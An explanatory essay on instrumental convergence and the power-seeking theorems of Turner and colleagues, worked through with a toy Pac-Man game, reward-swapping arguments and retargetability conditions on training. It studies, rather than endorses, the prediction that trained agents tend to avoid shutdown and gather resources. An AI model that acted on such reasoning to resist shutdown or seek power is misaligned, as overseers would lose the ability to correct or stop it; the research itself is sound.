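# When policies trained on different rewards reach the same intermediate states

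## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an intermediate, or instrumental, goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. A chess program, a delivery robot and a theorem prover have different jobs, but none of them can do its job while switched off, so the claim predicts that a capable enough agent of any of these kinds would act to stay running. The idea comes from the literature on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, where it is the main reason for expecting a machine with a harmless task to resist shutdown or gather resources.

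Most versions of the claim concern ideal agents, which always take the best action for their goal. Engineers train neural networks until their behaviour scores well, which does not produce ideal agents. A claim that trained networks also converge therefore needs a different argument.

### The informal argument

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the idea an early and influential form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He starts from any system that seeks goals and derives several "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such a system benefits from modelling and improving itself. As it improves, it will express its goals as an explicit utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. Almost any system with a utility function will then protect that function from changes, because a later version with different goals would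 stop pursuing the current ones. The remaining drives are to protect itself and to acquire resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because they have instrumental reasons to do so. A modest goal doesn't prevent this. One note describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can always run another test to be surer that there are 32, and it will keep acquiring resources for more tests as long as it doesn't have to give up anything it cares about. Another note gives the sea squirt's brain as an example of a generally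 useful thing that stops being useful. The larva swims around until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain.

The claim depends on how wide "a wide range of final goals" is. Some goals favour survival and others do not (an agent that wants only to be switched off has no reason to stay on). *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, proposes a way to measure this range by counting goals. The paper is partly a reply to sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, whom it cites for the suspicion that people who fear power-seeking machines are reading human instincts into them.

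### Pac-Man with three endings

The count takes place in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving a numerical score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man to build intuition, and the same example can introduce the vocabulary here. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he lives and can go on to a cherry or to an apple, where the game ends.

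A state is a complete description of the game at one moment, including where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and which fruit is left. An action is a move. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An outcome is what the policy brings about, which here is death, cherry or apple. Elsewhere the outcome may be a final observation or a whole trajectory, the sequence of states from start to finish. A reward function gives every state a number. Once the game is over, Pac-Man stays in the final state and collects its reward again at every step.

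The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Suppose death is one step away and gives a reward of 6, the cherry is two steps away and gives 10, and all other rewards are zero. With γ = 0.5, death is worth 3 and the cherry 2.5, so the agent does better to die. With γ = 0.9, death is worth 5.4 and the cherry 8.1, so the agent goes right to reach the cherry. An optimal policy collects the highest possible discounted total from every starting state.

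In practice, a training process takes a reward function and random settings, such as the seed that fixes a network's starting weights, and returns a probability distribution over policies. If it is run twice on the same reward, Pac-Man may learn two different routes, or may learn nothing useful in one of the runs. The 2021 theorem leaves out the training process and relates a reward function directly to the policies that are optimal for it.

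### Power as a number

Alexander Turner, the first author, came to the subject through earlier work on keeping robots from doing accidental damage, which he described on the interview podcast AXRP. His method penalized an agent for changing its ability to pursue randomly generated goals. The agent then walked around a box instead of pushing it irreversibly into a corner, although nobody had told it anything about boxes. Turner suspected that abilities go together. As he said of two arbitrary goals, "if you die, you can't do either." But he said that he had no formal account at the time of why random goals should protect the things people care about, and that he wrote the optimal-policy paper to find one.

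Turner and colleagues turn the hunch into a definition. Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by how well an ideal agent could do from a given state, on average over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here s is the state and R is a reward function drawn at random from a chosen distribution. V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total any policy can collect from s under R, and E is the average over the draws. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the state itself, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1, even though the totals grow without limit.

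To apply the formula to the toy game, let every state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead Pac-Man can only stay dead, so his power is the average of one draw, 1/2. A living Pac-Man one step from both fruits can take the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. With n reachable endings, power is n/(n + 1), so a junction next to 99 fruits would have a power of 0.99. Each additional option increases power, but by less than the one before.

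These figures depend on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution puts all its weight on a single function that rewards only being dead, death becomes the most powerful state in the game. So any claim that survival gives more power, or is optimal more often, has to specify the distribution.

### Counting the variants

The way out is to stop asking about one reward function at a time. Take a reward function that gives death 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, and exchange which outcome gets which number. Each result is a reward variant of the original, and the set of all of them is its orbit. Three different numbers can go to three outcomes in six ways, which Turner and Tadepalli list:

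| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Two variants make death optimal and four make survival optimal. The argument doesn't depend on the particular rewards. If death is strictly best under a reward function, swapping its reward with the cherry's makes the cherry strictly best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple strictly best. Each swap is reversible, so applying it to two different death-favouring functions never gives the same variant. The two swaps also never give the same variant as each other, because the cherry and the apple can't both be strictly best. Each function that favours death can therefore be matched with two that favour survival, without using any of them twice. The argument still holds when rewards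 are tied. For example, the function (10, 10, 0) has three variants, of which one makes survival strictly better and none makes death strictly better.

The claim describes an orbit-level tendency, meaning one that holds for most variants of every reward function, so stating it doesn't require choosing a distribution over rewards. It doesn't give the probability that a particular agent will survive. Estimating that would require knowing which variants engineers are likely to write, because they don't choose rewards at random.

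The general theorem applies to finite Markov decision processes, which are environments with finitely many states and actions where the agent sees the full state and the next state depends only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so all that matters is the state where it finally stays or the cycle of states it keeps repeating. A set of outcomes B contains a copy of a set A if some swap of labels carries all of A into B. For example, the set of cherry and apple contains a copy of the set of death, because swapping the labels "death" and "cherry" carries death into it. Turner and colleagues prove that if B contains a copy of A, and no other long-run outcome overlaps with either, then every orbit has at least as many variants that favour B as variants that favour A.

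The paper's Pac-Man example uses the full game. A player who walks into the nearest ghost reaches one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions on the game's states make it optimal not to die immediately. Few of these reward functions resemble the usual score. The same reasoning applies to shutdown if the environment represents it as a state the agent cannot leave. This condition is essential because an agent can stop briefly in most states and then move on. Most variants of a reward function will not make a robot stay forever in the exact centre of a room, but the robot may still cross the centre on its way elsewhere, which it cannot do with shutdown.

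The claim also requires a patient agent. In the toy game with rewards of 10, 6 and 0, if intermediate steps earn nothing and the discount factor γ is 0.5, death is optimal whenever its reward is more than half that of the better fruit. This happens in four of the six variants, reversing the earlier count. Turner and colleagues have a result that holds for every discount factor, but it requires the options after one move to mirror those after the other step by step, and they concede that few environments are so symmetrical.

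The move more likely to be optimal can also be the one that leads to less power. An appendix gives an environment in which, under independent uniform rewards, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second move is optimal with probability 2/3. Everything reachable from the weaker state is also reachable from the stronger one, but for most rewards the stronger one is a detour. The claim in the paper's title is safest at irreversible forks, where two moves lead to separate sets of outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. At these forks, the optimal move tends to be the one that leads to more power.

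### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Philosophers have taken up the second point, including Thorstad in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Another of Turner and colleagues' examples shows why the first point matters. A fork leads to two final states on the left, both easy to reach, and three on the right, two of which can each be reached only by choosing one exact action out of 10^(10^10). An ideal optimiser has more options on the right, but a learner that explores by trial and error will not find those two actions in any reasonable time, so it has more options on the left.

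Certain algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to converge on an optimal policy. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) explains why these guarantees are of little use for predicting what real agents will learn. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly updates an estimate of every state's value until a large reward anywhere has raised the estimate of every state that leads to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the agent would end up travelling to get it. Real agents do not learn this way, if only because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon die.

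The essay mainly disputes a second assumption, that a trained agent wants its reward. In training, reward changes the network by making some computations more likely to run again in similar situations. Which computations are strengthened depends on what the network was doing when the reward came. A robot rewarded each time it puts rubbish in a bin was presumably tracking rubbish and bins, so training strengthens that tracking, and the robot need not think about reward at all. You also can't tell from high reward which aim the network has picked up. If the rewarded fruit is the only red object in a maze, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects.

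The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection to this by the essayist gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay addresses one family of methods, model-free policy gradients, and he had said from the start that he had not analysed systems that begin as language models. That omission is now a large one, because a language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. But even the weaker claim, that reward need not become the goal, is a problem for the optimal-policy theorem, because what is best under a reward function then doesn't by itself establish what the trained network will do.

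In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about the optimal-policy results, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). He thought the post presented the role of reward functions so unrealistically that it would damage readers' intuitions. His criticism seems right about optimal policies as a frame, but perhaps too harsh on the counting. The count of six variants uses optimality only to assume that swapping the rewards also swaps what the agent does. Turner and Tadepalli drop optimality and make that response a condition on the training process instead.

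### The same states or the same aim

"Agents with different goals share an intermediate goal" can mean that their policies pass through the same states, or that something inside each agent represents the same aim, which the agent is in some sense trying to achieve. Bostrom's thesis is the second kind, since his agents pursue the intermediate goal because they have reasons to. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug. As a counterexample, he noted in *The Superintelligent Will* that many people with different plans in life file tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

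The theorems concern the states that policies reach. If we train one Pac-Man agent on a reward for the cherry and another on a reward for the apple, and training works, both will turn right at the start. One network might contain something like a wish to stay alive, while the other might have learned only that the first move is to the right. Both follow the same trajectory through the corridor, so counting reward variants cannot distinguish them. Moving the ghost to the other side would reveal the difference.

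For policies to share a state in this sense, the environment must have a larger set of outcomes, so that most variants send the agent somewhere in it, and a state the agent has to pass through to reach any of them. If Pac-Man starts with three separate doors, one each for death, cherry and apple, the table of six variants doesn't change, and four of them still favour survival. But each door is now the right one in only two variants, and cherry-seekers and apple-seekers have nothing in common after the first step. If both fruits are behind one door, that door is the right one in four variants. With a second door to the same two fruits, policies would no longer have to share a state, because some could use one door and some the other. Staying alive meets both conditions for nearly everything an agent might do later, which is why it heads every list of convergent goals. Money, computing power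 or a good vantage point in a maze may or may not meet them, depending on what else leads to the same places.

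## What condition on the training process is enough?

Swapping two rewards can swap what a training process produces, even if its policies are far from optimal. In a 2021 forum post, Turner made this a condition on training and called it the "training retargetability criterion". Turner and Tadepalli presented a different condition at NeurIPS in 2022. Both conditions are meant to show that, for every reward function in some class, training on most of its variants produces policies that reach the larger set of outcomes.

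When the larger set contains one copy of the smaller, the 2021 and 2022 conditions are both enough, and the 2022 condition covers more training processes. With two or more copies, the 2021 condition is too weak to support the conclusion Turner drew from it.

### The 2021 criterion

Suppose an environment has d possible outcomes and a reward function u gives each of them a number. For any set of outcomes X, let

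f(X | u) = the probability that a policy trained on reward u brings about something in X.

If 70 of every 100 training runs on u produce a Pac-Man who dies immediately, then f({death} | u) is 0.7. The definition doesn't require the policy to collect the reward well, or to represent the reward at all.

In an environment with chance events, a policy may be unable to guarantee any single outcome. Each member of X is then a lottery, which is a list of probabilities for the d outcomes. An outcome that the policy can guarantee is a lottery with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere.

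A swap φ exchanges the labels of some outcomes in pairs, so applying it twice changes nothing. For a set of outcomes A, φA is A with the labels exchanged. For a reward function u, φu gives each swapped outcome the number its partner had under u. If φ swaps death and the cherry, and u assigns 10 to death and 5 to the cherry, then φu assigns 5 to death and 10 to the cherry.

A set B contains n copies of A if there are n swaps φ₁, …, φₙ such that each φᵢ maps A into B and leaves all the other copies in place. For example, {cherry, apple} contains two copies of {death}. One swap exchanges death with the cherry, the other exchanges death with the apple, and each leaves the remaining fruit in place.

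Turner's criterion is that, for every reward function u in the class and for each of the n swaps,

f(A | u) ≤ f(φᵢA | φᵢu).

The left side is the probability that training on the original reward leads to A. The right side is the probability that training on the swapped reward, which gives A's rewards to a copy of A, leads to that copy. So training must reach the copy after the swap at least as often as it reached A before. If 70% of runs end in death when death has the reward of 10, then at least 70% must end with the cherry when the cherry has it. The class must also include every variant of each of its members, because the inequality has to hold both before and after a swap.

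A training process that responds only to the rewards, and otherwise treats the outcomes alike, satisfies the criterion with both sides equal. A process biased towards the copies also satisfies it, for instance if reaching the cherry is easier to learn than dying. A bias towards A can violate it, for instance if the cherry is so far away that training usually ends before the agent finds it.

Only differences that come up in training can affect f. If two corridors are identical for the first 50 steps and every training episode ends there, whatever lies beyond doesn't affect the trained policies, though it could greatly affect which policies are optimal over unlimited time. In this respect, the training version of the argument requires less symmetry in the environment than the optimal-policy theorem did.

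### The proof for one copy

A reward function u favours A if f(A | u) > f(B | u), and favours B if f(A | u) < f(B | u). For a single swap φ that carries A into B, the claim is that every orbit has at least as many variants that favour B as favour A.

Suppose that u favours A. Then:

1. f(B | φu) ≥ f(φA | φu), because φA is part of B, and a policy that does something in φA does something in B.
2. f(φA | φu) ≥ f(A | u), by the criterion.
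3. f(A | u) > f(B | u), because u favours A.
4. f(B | u) ≥ f(φA | u), again because φA is part of B.
5. f(φA | u) ≥ f(A | φu), by the criterion with φu as the starting reward. The criterion gives f(A | φu) ≤ f(φA | φφu), and φφu is u.

Line 3 makes the chain of inequalities strict, so f(B | φu) > f(A | φu), which means that φu favours B.

In Pac-Man, let A be death, B the two fruits, and φ the swap of death and the cherry. Suppose that training with rewards of 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple leads to death with probability 0.7, the cherry with 0.2 and the apple with 0.1. After the swap, line 2 requires the cherry to have probability at least 0.7, and line 5 limits death to at most 0.2, the cherry's probability before the swap. The criterion therefore makes the copy likely and A unlikely.

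The rest of the argument counts variants in the same way as for the six Pac-Man variants. Because φ is reversible, it matches each variant that favours A with its own variant that favours B, so at least as many variants favour B as favour A.

### More options without a copy

The proof needs B to contain a copy of A, and a larger number of options is no substitute. A reader of the 2021 post asked Turner for a case where B has more members than A and the conclusion still fails. He replied with this one:

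A = {(1, 0, 0)}, B = {(0, 0.3, 0.7), (0, 0.7, 0.3)}.

There are three outcomes. A has one member, which produces the first outcome for certain. B has two members, each a gamble between the second and third outcomes. B is larger, but it contains no copy of A, because relabeling the outcomes never turns a certainty into a gamble.

To see the failure, suppose that training reliably finds the option with the highest expected reward, and that the three outcomes are worth 10, 8 and 0 in some order. If the first outcome is worth 10, training leads to A. If it is worth 8, training still leads to A, because the better gamble is worth only 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. A gamble is the best option only if the first outcome is worth 0. Each case covers two variants, so training leads to A in four variants and to B in two.

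With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, B wins the middle case because 5 is less than 7, so the count becomes four to two for B. Neither set therefore has the advantage for every reward function. If the agent gains an option that always produces the second outcome, B contains a copy of A. The orbit of 10, 8 and 0 then splits three to three, and one copy of A guarantees B no more than this even split.

Turner thinks we can talk loosely about larger and smaller sets, as long as we remember that the formal results sometimes need more. That seems reasonable for death in a video game, where one ending is as certain as another. Talking this way is riskier when continuing means accepting gambles that the alternative avoids.

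### The published condition

In the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli replace the reward function with a general parameter θ, which can be a reward function or any other input that determines how the agent decides. They require only that the comparison between f(A | θ) and f(B | θ) change direction when θ is permuted. A process is simply retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, whenever θ favours A, φθ favours B (definition 3.3). The permutation can be any relabelling of the outcomes, including one that cycles three or more of them. As before, every orbit has at least as many variants that favour B as variants that favour A (proposition 3.4). The proof needs only the counting step from the one-copy case, because the reversal that the chain of inequalities had to establish is now part of the definition.

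The same φ has to work for every variant that favours A; it is not enough for each variant to have its own swap that leads to B. Suppose an untrained Pac-Man tends to walk into the ghost, and training can find the apple but never the cherry. Three reward functions each give 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the others. Rewarding death produces death, and so does rewarding the cherry, because the agent never finds the reward and keeps its old habit. Rewarding the apple produces survival. Swapping death with the apple turns the first function into the third, and swapping the cherry with the apple turns the second into the third, but no single swap does both. Two of the three variants favour death, although survival offers more outcomes.

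Turner and colleagues had asked in their paper on optimal policies whether more copies give a stronger tendency. If going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, they conjectured, then right should be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result of this kind. A process is multiply retargetable, with n permutations, if for each orbit we can choose φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for all the variants in the orbit that favour A (definition 3.5):

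- Each φᵢ turns a variant that favours A into one that favours B.
- The result is always in the class of permitted parameters.
- Different permutations never give the same result. If θ and θ′ both favour A and i ≠ j, then φᵢθ ≠ φⱼθ′.

The conclusion is that every orbit has at least n times as many variants that favour B as variants that favour A (theorem 3.6). To prove it, let O(A) be the set of variants in one orbit that favour A, and O(B) the set of those that favour B. The first two conditions place every φᵢO(A) inside O(B). Each φᵢO(A) has as many members as O(A), because a permutation is reversible. The third condition keeps φᵢO(A) and φⱼO(A) from overlapping. Therefore

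|O(B)| ≥ |φ₁O(A)| + … + |φₙO(A)| = n|O(A)|.

The second condition allows for a restricted class of rewards, which the 2021 criterion does not. Suppose designers always give the apple zero. Of the six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0, only two remain, one with 10 for death and one with 10 for the cherry. Swapping death and cherry turns one permitted function into the other, but swapping death and apple produces a function that the designers would never write. With only one usable swap, the guaranteed ratio falls from 2:1 to 1:1. This example does not show how closely the rewards that people write resemble full orbits.

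The definition doesn't involve the sizes of A and B. In one of the paper's examples, which has no rewards, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Exchanging 1 with each of the other five numbers gives five suitable permutations, and the agent chooses B for five times as many parameter values as A. Set sizes matter when showing that a particular process is retargetable, because extra copies provide the permutations.

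The name "retargetable" is slightly misleading, because a process that always reaches B, whatever the parameter, satisfies the definition trivially. No variant favours A, so there is nothing to redirect. A process that always reaches A fails the definition, because permuting the parameter cannot change its behaviour.

### A process that satisfies one condition and not the other

For one copy, any process that satisfies the 2021 inequality is simply retargetable, as the chain of five lines showed. The reverse is false. Imagine a training process that finds death and the apple in every run but finds the cherry in only 60% of runs. It then produces a policy that goes to the best outcome it has found. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities are:

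| Rewards for death, cherry, apple | Death | Cherry | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first row gives death a probability of 1. Swapping the rewards of death and the cherry gives the cherry a probability of only 0.6, which violates the 2021 inequality. But survival is then more likely than death, which is all the published condition requires. Each swap turns both death-favouring variants into survival-favouring ones, and the four resulting variants are all different. The theorem therefore applies to this orbit with n = 2, and the table confirms that four variants favour survival and two favour death.

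If the process finds the cherry in only 40% of runs, the third variant also favours death, and the orbit splits three to three. The death–cherry swap no longer works, but the death–apple swap works for all three variants that now favour death. An outcome that is somewhat harder to learn can therefore still count as a full copy, but only if training finds it more often than not.

This tolerance makes the published condition more useful for real training, where some outcomes are nearly always harder to reach than others. The 2021 inequality requires a copy to be at least as easy to learn as the original in every respect that affects f, which is rarely true in an environment with both long and short corridors.

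### Two copies that collide

Turner's 2021 theorem covers any number of copies. According to the theorem, if the inequality holds for all n swaps, at least n times as many variants favour B as favour A. This is correct for n = 1 but not for n = 2, because two variants that favour A can become the same variant that favours B when different swaps act on them.

For a counterexample, let the outcomes be a, b₁ and b₂, with a fourth possibility that training fails. Failure has a fixed reward and takes no part in the swaps. Start with rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for the other three. Exchange the rewards of a and b₁, then those of a and b₂, then a and b₁ again, and continue to alternate. This produces all six variants and then returns to the first. Now suppose that the training process behaves as follows:

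| Variant | Rewards for a, b₁, b₂ | P(a) | P(b₁) | P(b₂) | P(failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 5, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 5, 10, 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0, 10, 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 5, 0, 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Let A be {a} and B be {b₁, b₂}, so that B contains two copies of A. Swapping a with either b₁ or b₂ turns even-numbered variants into odd-numbered ones and vice versa. The inequality holds from every even-numbered variant because a has probability 0.4 before the swap and the copy swapped with it has 0.4 afterward. It holds from every odd-numbered variant because a has probability 0 there. The process therefore satisfies the 2021 criterion for both copies. But A wins in variants 0, 2 and 4, and B wins only in variants 1, 3 and 5, although two copies should have given B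 at least four of the six.

The collision is easy to find in the table. Variants 0 and 2 both favour A. Exchanging the rewards of a and b₁ turns variant 0 into variant 1, and exchanging those of a and b₂ turns variant 2 into variant 1. The counting proof would use variant 1 twice, which the third published condition forbids. (If failure also takes part in the swaps, there are 24 variants, and the same alternation between even and odd splits them 12 to 12.)

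Nobody would want such a training process, because it produces a in variant 2, where a has the lowest reward, and never produces a in variant 3, where a has the highest. The inequality compares the probability of a only with the probability of the copy that took over a's reward. It places no limit on the other copy, so it doesn't exclude this process.

Turner and Tadepalli deal with this in an appendix, where their general lemma about orbits has an extra condition. If a variant favours B, exchanging the rewards of A and one copy must not make any other copy less probable. They show that the condition is necessary with a similar six-variant table that also splits three to three, although its entries include 2 and so can't be probabilities. The example above fails the condition. Variant 1 favours B and gives b₂ a probability of 0.4, but exchanging the rewards of a and b₁ leads back to variant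 0, where b₂ has probability 0.

The extra condition rules out collisions. To prove this, let B₁ and B₂ be the two copies of A, and suppose that u and w both favour A and that φ₁u and φ₂w are the same variant v. The 2021 inequality gives f(A | w) ≤ f(B₂ | v). Since v favours B and φ₁v = u, the extra condition gives f(B₂ | v) ≤ f(B₂ | u). Since B₂ is part of B and u favours A, f(B₂ | u) < f(A | u). Hence f(A | w) < f(A | u). The same argument with u and w exchanged gives f(A | u) < f(A | w), a contradiction.

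A second lemma in the appendix repairs the criterion more simply, by requiring the inequality for every set of outcomes instead of only for A. The swap φ₁ leaves B₂ in place, so the inequality for B₂ gives f(B₂ | u) ≤ f(B₂ | φ₁u). Starting from φ₁u gives the reverse inequality, so the two probabilities are equal. Under this requirement, exchanging the rewards of A and one copy therefore cannot change the probability of another copy.

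Real training could easily violate this. The process that finds the cherry in 60% of runs is one example. With rewards of 0, 10 and 5, it falls back on the apple in 40% of runs, but if we swap the rewards for death and the cherry, it never goes to the apple. The lemmas don't apply to that process, yet it still has the full two-to-one majority. The lemmas are a convenient way to prove that the swapped rewards are distinct, but when they don't apply, one can still check this directly.

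### What "most" counts

The factor of n compares only the variants that favour B with those that favour A, leaving out variants for which A and B are equally probable. If we include them, B is at least as probable as A in at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit, which is two thirds for n = 2.

When there are ties, the word "most" can overstate the result. One of the agents that Turner and Tadepalli consider picks at random among all outcomes with a reward of at least 3. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for the three Pac-Man outcomes, it always survives in the two variants where death has a reward of 0. In the other four, death and one fruit both qualify, so the agent picks each half the time. The theorem holds with n = 2 because no variant favours death, but only a third of the variants strictly favour survival.

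The count also doesn't measure how strongly each variant favours one side. Suppose a reward for death always produces death, while a reward for either fruit produces survival in 51% of runs and death in the rest. Two of the three variants that reward a single outcome then favour survival, but if someone picks one of the three at random and trains on it once, the chance of death is (1 + 0.49 + 0.49)/3, or 66%.

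Such a case can't arise under the 2021 inequality, which controls averages. If we sum each side over all the variants in an orbit, the right side equals the total probability of copy i, because the swap φᵢ only reorders the variants. So each copy is, on average, at least as probable as A. If the n copies don't overlap, B is on average at least n times as probable as A. The six-variant example fits this exactly, with averages of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, although its variants split evenly. Turner's 2021 criterion therefore gives a factor of n for average probabilities, not for the number of variants.

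Comparisons that hold for most variants can also be cyclic. Suppose a reward function penalises one of three outcomes, x, y or z. When it penalises x, training leads to y with probability 1/2, z with probability 1/3 and x with probability 1/6. When it penalises y, these probabilities apply to z, x and y respectively, and when it penalises z, they apply to x, y and z. The penalised outcome is always the least probable, as it should be. Yet x is more probable than y, y more probable than z, and z more probable than x, each for two of the three variants. So we can't in general combine two orbit-level tendencies to obtain a third, or use them to rank everything an agent might do.

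Even the averages don't give the probability of a real event, because designers don't choose among the variants at random. If 99 variants in an orbit favour survival and one favours death, a company could still train a thousand agents on the one that favours death.

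## Which learning algorithms meet the condition?

Rules that choose among outcomes by reward alone meet the condition exactly, and so does a simple learner that starts by treating every action alike. Deep networks are harder to judge because they generalise from one situation to similar ones, which makes some variants of a reward much easier to learn than others.

### Choosing by expected reward

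Turner and Tadepalli show that many rules for picking an outcome meet the condition when the agent already knows the reward of every outcome it can reach. A maximiser takes the outcome with the highest reward, and a minimiser takes the one with the lowest. Boltzmann choice gives each outcome a probability proportional to e^(reward/T), where a higher temperature T weakens the preference for high rewards. Best-of-k draws k outcomes at random and keeps the best. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes whose reward reaches a threshold. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over the outcomes, keeps the fraction q of it with the highest rewards, and draws from that.

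The table below shows the probability that each of these rules leads to death when the three Pac-Man outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0. Each column fixes the reward for death and covers two of the six variants, because the fruits can have the other two rewards in either order.

| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimise | 0 | 0 | 1 |
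| Boltzmann choice, T = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| Best of two random draws | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Quantilise, uniform base, q = 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Satisfice, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pick an outcome at random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always go to the ghost | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first five rules make death more likely than survival in exactly two of the six variants. The satisficer and the random picker never do. The rule that always goes to the ghost makes death more likely in all six, so it fails the condition.

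Turner and Tadepalli also prove that any rule that depends only on the options' expected rewards meets the condition, with the full factor of n if B contains n copies of A. This is because relabelling an option and the rewards together does not change the option's expected reward. For example, a gamble with a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple is worth 7 if the cherry is worth 10 and the apple 0. If we exchange the labels "cherry" and "death" in both the gamble and the rewards, it becomes a gamble with a 70% chance of death, still worth 7. The rule therefore uses the same expected rewards as before and picks the relabelled option exactly as often as it picked the original. Turner's inequality then holds with equality for every set of outcomes, which also rules out colliding copies. The theorem covers even unusual rules, such as taking the option whose expected reward is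 closest to a random number, or flipping a coin to decide whether to satisfice or maximise.

It does need the swaps to leave the whole menu unchanged. Suppose the menu contains death, the cherry, and an even gamble between the cherry and the apple. Swapping death with the cherry turns the gamble into one between death and the apple, which isn't on the menu. Across the six ways to assign rewards of 10, 8 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple, a maximiser of expected reward chooses death three times, the cherry twice and the gamble once. It therefore chooses death more often than the cherry, although both are certain outcomes and {cherry} contains a copy of {death}.

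By this argument, whatever danger comes from the larger set having more members also applies to quantilisers and satisficers, though both have a reputation for being mild. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers as a safer alternative to maximisers. A satisficer sounds less dangerous than a maximiser because it stops at "good enough", but most of the good-enough options may lie in the larger set.

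A quantiliser can avoid the tendency if its base distribution isn't uniform. Suppose the base gives death a probability of 0.9 and each fruit 0.05, and the agent draws from the top half. Even when death has the lowest reward, the two fruits fill only a fifth of that half and the agent dies with probability 0.8, so all six variants favour death. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the tendency holds as long as the base gives every option in B at least as much probability as any option in A.

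All of these rules pick an outcome and then bring it about. Learners act one move at a time, and choosing moves at random is very different from choosing an outcome at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to turning a steering wheel at random versus driving to a random destination. Pac-Man mostly gets eaten early if he moves at random, but if he picks a final state at random and knows how to get there, he usually has to survive for a long time first. So a learner has to find the outcomes before it can choose among them.

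### A learner with a table

In his 2021 post, Turner works through an example small enough to compute exactly. From the start state, the agent can go up, right or down, and each action leads to a different final state. One final state has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The agent learns by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state and moves an action's estimate towards what the agent receives after taking it. The learning rate is 1, so each new reward replaces the old estimate. All estimates start at −100.

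The agent uses ε-greedy exploration. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it takes one of the other two. After each action it returns to the start. After 100 actions, training ends and the policy always takes the action with the highest estimate.

The only way for training to go wrong is never to try the rewarded action. On the first step all estimates are equal, so the agent misses that action with probability 2/3. The action it did try now has an estimate of 0, which looks far better than −100, so the agent repeats it except when it explores. Each of the remaining 99 steps then tries the rewarded action with probability ε/2. The chance of missing it throughout is

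(2/3)(1 − ε/2)^99.

For ε = 0.1, this is about 0.4%, so training produces a policy that goes to the rewarded state in 99.6% of runs and to each of the other two in 0.2%. This holds whichever state has the reward, so swapping the rewards swaps the probabilities. The process therefore meets the condition with equality. Two of the three variants lead to {up, right}, and one leads to {down}.

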